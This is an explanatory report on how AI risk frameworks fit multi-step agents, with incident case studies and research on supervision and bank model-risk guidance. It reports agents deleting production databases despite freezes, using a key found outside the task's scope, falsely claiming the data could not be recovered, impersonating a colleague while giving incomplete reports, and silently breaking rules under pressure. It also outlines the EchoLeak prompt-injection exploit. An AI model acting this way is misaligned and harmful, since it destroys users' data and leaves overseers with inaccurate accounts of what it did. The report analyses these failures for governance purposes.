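# AI risk management frameworks and their gaps for multi-step agentic workflows

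## Multi-step agents and what risk frameworks assume about them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools, whereas a chatbot only writes text and a scoring model only returns a number. Organisations use agents for work that takes many steps across several computer systems, such as repairing a program, filing expenses or paying bills. A risk management framework sets out what an organisation should do to limit harm from its systems, and who in the organisation should do it. Most existing AI frameworks were written for simpler systems that take in a defined input, process it and return a result for a person to use. Because agents work differently, regulators and standards bodies spent much of 2026 amending older texts or writing new ones to deal with them.

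### How an agent works

Computer scientists have long disagreed about what the word "agent" means. Software engineers have now more or less agreed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition the developer Simon Willison defended in 2025. The agents discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind today's chatbots.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the loop more fully. The user states a goal. The model drafts a plan and then writes a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as a database query, an email or a payment. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the model stops to ask a person.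 In Anthropic's example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the cap amount, so it asks permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, a step that was not in the original request. It then reads the policy, revises its plan and continues.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment (the files, websites and systems the agent can reach). A rule such as "never submit an expense without the user's confirmation" is part of the harness. Two firms can therefore run the same model and face quite different risks, and testing the model alone will not show the difference.

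Memory, credentials and sub-agents extend the basic loop, and each adds risks. Memory lets an agent carry information from one session to the next, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that this information can be wrong or malicious. Credentials are the logins and keys that make tool calls work. It is easiest to let the agent use the employee's own login, but then the agent can do everything the employee can. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends short-lived permissions tied to a single task. Sub-agents are further agents to which the main agent hands parts of the job. They often work in parallel, so a person checking the work no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow.

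Some official bodies use a separate term for that last arrangement. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises an expert group's work, defines an "AI agent" as one system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work over long periods with little supervision. Many writers ignore the distinction. Syed and colleagues use "agentic AI" for single agents too, but their definition adds a condition that others leave out, that people oversee the system far less often than it acts. On that reading, a system that asks permission before every step is not agentic, which makes the definition demanding, but it correctly ties the supervision problem to how often people check the system relative to how often it acts.

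### Kinds of framework

Gekker and colleagues describe a risk management framework for agents as a structured set of lifecycle activities (what to test before release and monitor afterwards), roles (who is accountable for the system), decision points (when someone must decide whether it may continue) and controls (technical limits on what it can do). Documents that fit this description differ greatly in how binding they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how different instruments define autonomous and agentic AI, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, Singapore's governance framework and a proposal by two academics. That set is sensible for comparing definitions, but a firm that wants to know what it must do has to sort the documents by the consequences of ignoring them.

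Regulators and courts enforce binding law and can usually impose fines. The EU AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation are the main examples for AI. Supervisory guidance comes from an authority that already oversees a firm and describes what its examiners will look at. Voluntary frameworks, such as NIST's, carry no penalty, and organisations adopt as much of them as they like. Certifiable standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, set requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate. A voluntary framework can also become contractually binding on a supplier if a customer writes it into a contract and the supplier signs.

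Supervisory guidance is the hardest of these to classify. In November 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the document does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare answers. In banking and well beyond it, what a system is allowed to do matters more than how sophisticated it is. The OCC observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

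The phrase "super intelligence" in that title means artificial intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the older term. The order appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October, and US federal documents have generally used "super intelligence", or SI, since then. Only the name changed, because the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms were still in use on the websites of several departments. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

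That statutory definition describes a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. It does not mention actions such as making payments or sending emails. A lawyer could classify these as "decisions", but the drafters seem to have had in mind outputs that a system gives to a person.

### The processing-service model

Much of AI governance grew up around the same picture: AI as a service that receives something, processes it as instructed and gives something back. *Processing-service model* is a convenient label for it, though not a legal term. The model rests on three assumptions:

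1. The inputs are known, and the user supplies them.
2. The output is a discrete thing that somebody can check.
3. A person stands between the output and its effect.

Few frameworks state these assumptions outright, but the assumptions are implicit in requirements such as documenting the input data, measuring the accuracy of the outputs and having a competent person review the result before anyone relies on it.

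The assumptions hold well enough for many systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five types: hand-coded rules, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that they cannot, general-purpose models such as the LLMs behind chatbots, and agents. One of its examples is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff know what data go into it, the score is a single number, and a person at the county decides what to do next. Even a chatbot, which can produce almost any text, returns an output only after it receives an input.

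Rystrøm and colleagues see agents as a break from earlier AI systems because agents run repeated rounds of reasoning and action in an open environment instead of reacting to an input. This changes what oversight has to assess. An auditor can check afterwards whether a classifier's answer was right, but overseeing an agent means judging whether the limits on a continuing process are adequate, which requires monitoring the agent while it runs and having some means of stepping in. Gekker and colleagues reach a similar view from a security perspective. They judge that evaluating outputs alone is insufficient for agents, and find that NIST's framework and the ISO guidance are less specific about tool use, memory and multi-step execution than about the rest of risk management. One of them co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, as the paper discloses, but readers can check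 the finding about NIST and ISO against the texts themselves.

Frameworks commonly use two terms when they discuss the person in the third assumption. With a *human in the loop*, an action takes effect only after somebody has approved it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while somebody watches and can intervene. A *checkpoint* is a set point in a workflow at which the agent must stop for approval, so it puts a person in the loop at that point only. Anthropic's coding product offers an intermediate arrangement, in which the user can review, edit and approve the agent's whole plan before it starts and can still intervene later. This spares people a stream of small requests, which the company says they sometimes tune out. However, the user approves steps before anyone has seen the circumstances in which the agent will carry them out. In the expense case, for example, the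 approved plan would have contained nothing about a nightly cap.

Gekker and colleagues advise firms against relying on another agent to give approvals. Two-person approval works because two people know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes, whereas agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same tricks.

### Two hundred invoices a week

Suppose a firm tells an agent to clear the 200 invoices its suppliers send each week. One employee is responsible and receives a summary every Friday. For simplicity, assume every invoice takes the same nine steps.

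| Step | What the agent does | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the supplier's email | Nothing |
| 2 | Extracts the invoice | Nothing |
| 3 | Finds the matching order | Nothing |
| 4 | Notices that the bank details have changed | Nothing |
| 5 | Looks for confirmation outside the firm | Nothing in the firm's records |
| 6 | Updates the supplier record | The account that future payments go to |
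| 7 | Schedules the payment | Money is due to leave the firm |
| 8 | Writes to the supplier | An outsider has a message from the firm |
| 9 | Logs the case | The firm's own account of what happened |

Step 5 is there because a message announcing a supplier's new bank account may be genuine, but fake messages like this are also a standard way to steal from a company.

An older product that read each invoice and filled in a form for a clerk would have fitted the processing-service model easily. The agent doesn't fit it, because the employee gave it only one instruction and it found everything else itself. Each case also begins with an email written by an outsider, which can contain text meant for the agent and not for the firm, an attack known as prompt injection. Syed and colleagues attribute this weakness to current LLMs not reliably separating trusted instructions from other text they read.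 Web pages that the agent consults at step 5 can be used for the same attack.

The output is also hard to identify. The employee gets a summary, but the results that matter are an altered account number, a queued payment and a letter, each in a different place. The Australian Government's background material on agentic AI describes workflows that return outputs after actions are "completed or queued for approval". When the actions are already complete, the output is a report of what the agent has done.

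An agent's status reports can convey very little about what it has done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an example from the published log of a test run in a simulated software company. The agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 further turns that it was waiting for a reply. The reports were true, but they mentioned neither the renaming nor the misdirected message, the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

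The Friday summary may arrive after the money has gone, so the employee may have no chance to review the agent's output before it takes effect. The employee is not in the loop, and is on the loop only in the loosest sense, because watching helps only if there is still time to stop something.

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all nine steps are right is 0.99^9, or about 0.914. About 8.6% of invoices would then contain at least one error, which is about 17 of the 200 each week. The 99% figure is illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 95%, about 74 invoices a week would contain errors, and at 99.9%, about two would. To bring the number below one, the agent would need to get each step right more than 99.94% of the time.

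In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work the same calculation backwards to find how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a chosen level. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps is the logarithm of that level divided by the logarithm of the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, which is fewer than eight invoices. They also find the formula encouraging, because once accuracy is high, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the possible task length.

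Reviewing all nine steps for 200 invoices means checking 1,800 actions. At 30 seconds each, this takes 15 hours, or about two working days of the employee's week. A single checkpoint before each payment would take an hour and forty minutes. But by step 7 the agent has already changed the supplier record, so an employee who compares the payment with the record will find that they match. A checkpoint before step 6 would catch a false bank account but not a payment of the wrong amount. Errors in the bank details matter more than errors in the log because they can cost the full amount of the invoice.

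These calculations assume independence, and the true figure could be higher or lower if that assumption fails. An agent sometimes notices and corrects its own mistakes, which would bring the weekly count below 17. How often that happens depends on the model. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on two sets of multi-turn tool tasks. If the invoice agent did as well, the weekly count would drop from 17 to about 14. A bigger model may do better, but not necessarily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest of the three models tested corrected only 16.7%. Those models are now old, and the strongest one had far fewer errors to correct, which were perhaps harder.

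Errors early in a task can also lead a model to make more errors later. Sinha and colleagues gave models a deliberately routine task in which they had to look up words in a list, find the number beside each, and keep a running total. Nearly all the models completed the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in that trial got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models did no better in this respect. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. That is encouraging for users of current models, but the task involved no dishonest suppliers and required no judgement.

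Memory links errors across invoices too. If the agent stores a wrong rule about one supplier, it makes the same mistake on every later invoice from that supplier. A crash can have a similar result. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. The average over a year might still be 17 bad invoices a week. If errors were independent, most weeks would have between about 10 and 25. Linked errors can instead leave a month with no bad invoices and then affect fifty at once, so a sample from a quiet week is little help in predicting the next week.

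Wang and colleagues also studied where errors began in 95 failed runs of six older multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, which would be around step 2 of a nine-step invoice. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An LLM annotated the runs, though the researchers compared its results with human labels for most of them. Because every run had failed, the figures cannot show how often agents catch an error in time. They do suggest that evidence of a wrong payment will often be among the 1,800 entries in the agent's log, while the employee reads the Friday summary instead of the log.

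## How deployed agents fail and how people supervise them

Two companies, one in 2025 and one in 2026, lost their live databases because of an agent's actions, with no attacker involved. Both published enough detail for outsiders to follow each step. In a third case, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant could have let an outsider use the assistant against its user, although no attacker is known to have done so.

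### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit's service lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app this way. The agent then deleted the live production database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

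Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to production systems. In practice, the freeze consisted of chat messages, including eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that came back empty and then issued destructive commands. Lemkin had assumed that the development version of the app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version.

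The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, and SaaStr recovered its data. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had little to base its answer on.

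Of the three assumptions in the processing-service model, the third failed first, because nobody reviewed the command before it reached the data. The second failed next, because Lemkin could have checked the agent's statement about recovery but seems to have believed it for a while. Keeping test data apart from live data, as software teams routinely do, would have been enough. Replit announced within days that it would separate the two and confine the agent to the development side by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy for most apps. Most of the detail about the freeze rests on Lemkin's account, but the shared database is hard to dispute, since Replit changed its product to get rid of it.

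### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder published a long account the day after the loss, and the hosting company, Railway, answered with its own, which makes this the better documented of the two deletions. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the events of Friday 24 April ran as follows:

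1. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the firm's test environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It looked for a key that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains, but the key also gave authority to delete data.
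5. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out at once without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and the backups appeared to have been deleted with it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

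Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the key, the request and the immediate deletion. Crane believed the backups were stored inside the deleted volume, but Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps emergency copies elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both sides said the data were back, which supports Railway's account of the backups.

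Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about what Railway's keys can do. Crane complained that every key could do everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower keys, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. These limits restrict where a key works, but not which operations it permits. Only a separate login scheme for outside apps restricts operations. A narrower key for managing the live service's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that service's data.

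Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. This answer is good evidence that the agent had such a rule, since Crane found it consistent with Cursor's documentation and the firm's own project settings, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Syed and colleagues count explanations that do not reflect a model's actual process among the standard failures of agents, and a model asked angrily about a deleted database will probably apologize whatever the cause.

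Here the first assumption failed along with the third, because the user had never supplied the key that the agent used for the deletion. The most reliable ordinary control was a delay before deletion. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when a person made them through its dashboard, but carried them out immediately when a program requested them. That was a reasonable design when the programs were scripts that an engineer had written and tested. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for program requests. It could have acted sooner, because another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard.

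### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim discovered that a stranger could use prompt injection in an email to make Copilot disclose confidential material it had access to, without the recipient clicking on anything. The researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published in June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (TechRepublic, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

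The first assumption failed on its own here. The employee supplied a question, and the system fetched everything else, including text written by an outsider. Copilot in this role is closer to a chatbot than to an agent, so the problem with inputs predates software that can take long chains of actions. Giving the system more tools increases what an attacker could make it do.

Existing access controls did not address this flaw. TechRepublic notes that Copilot follows strict permission rules, but these govern what the assistant may read on the employee's behalf, and they allowed it to read both the stranger's email and the confidential files. Willison (2025) describes the general pattern as a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft. The way out is usually the easiest to close, since an email assistant that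 cannot read email from outsiders is not much use. Customers could not fix the flaw themselves and depended entirely on Microsoft for about four months after the researchers reported it.

### Why agents break rules

In both deletions, the agent violated written instructions it had been given. Many companies rely on such instructions because adding a sentence to a prompt is quicker than changing permissions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests how reliably models follow a written rule when they have a reason to ignore it.

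The researchers set up twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company chat and asked each to choose a toner cartridge supplier. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. Two of the five suppliers had the relevant certificate, and the cheaper one charged $5,200. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800, delivered faster and offered better quality. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what they told the model about fines, and they repeated each request 25 times.

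When the rule was a plain command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The results were much more uneven when the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. They put the expected cost of that fine at about $480, while obeying the rule cost $2,400 more than the cheapest offer. Some models seem to have treated the fine as a price for breaking the rule. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each of six models chose a certified supplier.

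| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

With 25 trials per cell, differences of about ten points mean little, but Gemini's fall from 100% to 34% is far too large to be chance. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would keep following the rules. A firm that changes the model behind its agent may therefore change how well the agent follows rules, even if it keeps every instruction the same.

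Pressure from users had larger effects. When the rule was neutrally worded and the fine was small, a message citing an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5, and three stayed at zero. Blanket permission from a manager produced zero compliance in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. But asking a model to double-check its answer often led it to correct a violation, while most models that had chosen a certified supplier kept their choice.

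The study's overall compliance rates, from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, are harder to interpret because they pool results from a plain command, a neutral statement that the regulation exists, and a version adding that it's "not mandatory". A human buyer who chose the cheap supplier after reading the last version would hardly be breaking a rule. The results under the plain command are stronger evidence, and they still show that an irrelevant-looking detail can make a model disregard a clear instruction. The study covers one regulation in one imaginary company, and most of the twelve models are openly available ones that firms choose for cost or privacy, so it cannot show how the most capable models of late 2026 would behave. The assistant also only recommended a supplier, so a person could still have refused to place the order.

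### How people supervise agents

If instructions are unreliable, a good deal depends on the people watching. The largest body of data on what they do comes from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use Claude Code, its coding agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops, for whatever reason.)

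Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. That is plausible, but users who reach 750 sessions within a few months are a self-selected group and may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The interruptions are also often not about safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing context or a correction, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

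The median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An attentive person can easily follow 45 seconds of work but is probably doing something else during a 45-minute stretch. People also need enough time to interrupt an agent, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls made by software that other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex tasks, where the work was harder to check. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The rate is low partly because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where most mistakes can be corrected later. By comparison,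 the invoice agent described earlier writes to an outsider in one of its nine steps.

Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and manual checks showed that Claude had sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when they did not, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. The company could not link separate calls into complete tasks or see whether a customer had a person review the results later. Its data also do not cover other developers' agents.

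Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the tendency to tune out permission requests "approval fatigue." The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate classifier that examines each tool call blocked 89% of the same commands.

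The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both together would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. In this experiment, a human check behind the automatic one added almost no protection. This complicates the advice from Gekker and colleagues against letting another agent give approvals. Their concern about shared blind spots is sound, but in practice the alternative may be a tired person who approves requests without checking them.

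The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with real systems at stake might do better. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that performed better. It also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

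Since 14 August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. Users of these products therefore no longer approve each action unless they ask to, or unless the classifier blocks so many steps that the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That seems right, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can review properly when requests are few and each is worth reading. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though, since the user may often just have wanted something else.

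### More output than people can review

The strongest evidence that lighter supervision can work comes from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month, while the share of changes later reversed and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

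Over the same period, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. Human attention per change fell sharply, but the usual signs of trouble did not appear.

This counts against the view that close human review of every step is indispensable, but the evidence has limits. Because output doubled, a flat share of reversed changes means that the number of reversed changes roughly doubled too. Changes are also reversed only if somebody notices the fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code, and faults in the last months of changes may not have surfaced before the data ended. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable site because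 it paid for the tools without limits. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the researchers are confident that it raised output but not about the exact amount.

Software development also has a safeguard that most other work lacks. A pull request lets someone review a change before it takes effect, and even an accepted change is usually easy to reverse. Because these results come from a process with that checkpoint, they don't show that a company can safely remove the one before a bank transfer.

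Review has also declined in open-source projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading AI projects had more code but fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was much lower still for automated accounts. This could mean that the code is better, or simply longer. They are more concerned that people approve work they do not understand. They cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without it, and were not significantly faster on average.

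The proposed remedy, intended for laboratories that use AI to build AI, is for an independent auditor to pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, development of that part would stop until somebody could. Checking only a sample limits the work involved. A finance department could similarly ask the employee in charge of an agent to explain a few randomly chosen payments, to check that the employee is actually supervising it.

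### Incomplete reports

People who don't watch an agent work depend on what it reports afterwards. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 trials in which a model chose an uncertified supplier, and found that its stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of them. The other 4% were silent violations, in which the model recommended the supplier based on price, quality or delivery without mentioning the regulation.

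Violations were more likely to be silent when nobody pressed the model to ignore the rule. In these basic trials, between 7% and 27% of each model's violations were silent. When users applied pressure and the prompt contained no extra instruction to obey the law, the share was 5% or less for every model. One possible explanation is that models argue with a pushy user and mention the rule in doing so. A reviewer would then be most likely to miss a violation in a routine case. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 were among the models that followed the rule most often, but they also had the highest overall shares of violations that were silent. Choosing a model that usually follows the rule therefore does not guarantee that it will report the times it doesn't.

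A recommendation that leaves out the regulation can still be accurate in every sentence, so the reader has no reason to doubt it. Asking the same agent for more detail may not help, as Lemkin found when he asked about recovery. Records kept by the systems an agent acts on are a better check, because the agent does not write them. In the PocketOS case, Railway had received the agent's request and could confirm what it had deleted.

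## US bank guidance on model risk

US regulators have published guidance on checking banks' statistical models since at least 1997, when the OCC issued a bulletin on credit scoring. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the best-known version in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve supervisory letter number. It states more openly than most frameworks the assumption that a model takes input, processes it and produces output. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes AI agents, and less than seven months later the OCC published a separate framework for examiners that includes them.

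### SR 11-7 and the credit score

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It divided every model into an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form the business can use.

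Credit scoring fits the processing-service model almost perfectly. The inputs are facts such as an applicant's repayment history and current debts. A formula weighs them, and the report is a number that a loan officer compares with a cut-off. Many banks let software make that comparison, but they still choose the cut-off in advance.

According to SR 11-7, a model can cause harm if it contains errors or if people misuse a sound one, for example by applying a score built on credit card customers to mortgages. The guidance recommended several controls, all well suited to credit scores.

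Before a bank uses a model, people who did not build it validate it by checking its data, formula and reports. They can also run it on past applicants whose data the developers did not use to build it. The validation results remain informative once the model is in use because the formula stays the same until somebody changes it.

The guidance called the principle behind this work "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It depended on their incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching a credit score has the wrong incentive, and a junior analyst whom nobody listens to lacks influence. A competent reviewer can build a second score from the same data and show the developers where theirs does worse.

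Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what later happens. Suppose a credit score implies that 2% of 5,000 borrowers, or 100 people, will default within a year. If defaults are independent, the actual number should be between about 80 and 120 in most years. If 160 people default, either the score is wrong about this group or the economy has changed since the bank built the score. Either way, the bank learns of the problem within a year. Even for credit scores, the method is imperfect because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

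The last of these controls is the model inventory, a list of the bank's models with details such as their purpose, owner and most recent validation. A bank can easily keep an inventory of credit-scoring models, since each has a name, a version and a department that uses it.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the replacement. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The Federal Reserve published the guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC published it for national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The bulletin also withdrew the 1997 text on credit scoring and the OCC's handbook for examining models. In its announcement, the OCC (2026) linked the change to its efforts to "reduce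 unnecessary burden" on banks.

The new definition of a model is narrower. It covers only complex quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and fixed rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also drops the list of three components, but it still describes a model as something that processes input data into quantitative estimates.

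The Federal Reserve's newer guidance keeps most of SR 11-7's method but words it less strictly. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before then if it limits the model or monitors it more closely. The newer text describes keeping a model inventory as common industry practice, whereas SR 11-7 told banks to keep one. For models a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to identify them, monitor their performance and notice if they become material.

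The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business that community banks traditionally don't. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for failing to comply, but a footnote says they may still act over violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

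Another footnote puts generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of both. Rapid change is a fair reason not to write detailed requirements, but the exclusion gave banks less help with these systems than with others, even though banks had the least experience checking them.

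### A gap, or a general duty

Commentators disagreed about how much the exclusion mattered. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, argues that the OCC was right to stop applying a framework that fitted language models badly, since rigid use of it had slowed careful adoption. But it considers removing the framework without a replacement dangerous. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents and who challenges the results, and the bank would have to answer without knowing what they considered adequate.

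To show that guidance can bind in practice, American Banker adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 is a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to report their rules to Congress, and its definition of "rule" includes guidance with no legal force, so the finding did not settle what banks had to do. Stronger evidence is that examiners used SR 11-7 for fifteen years and banks built whole departments around it.

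The opposing view starts from the same footnote that excludes agents. The footnote also says that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took this side in September, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use to make sure AI systems operate safely. One possible tool is the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which is relevant whenever a bank rents a language model from an outside company.

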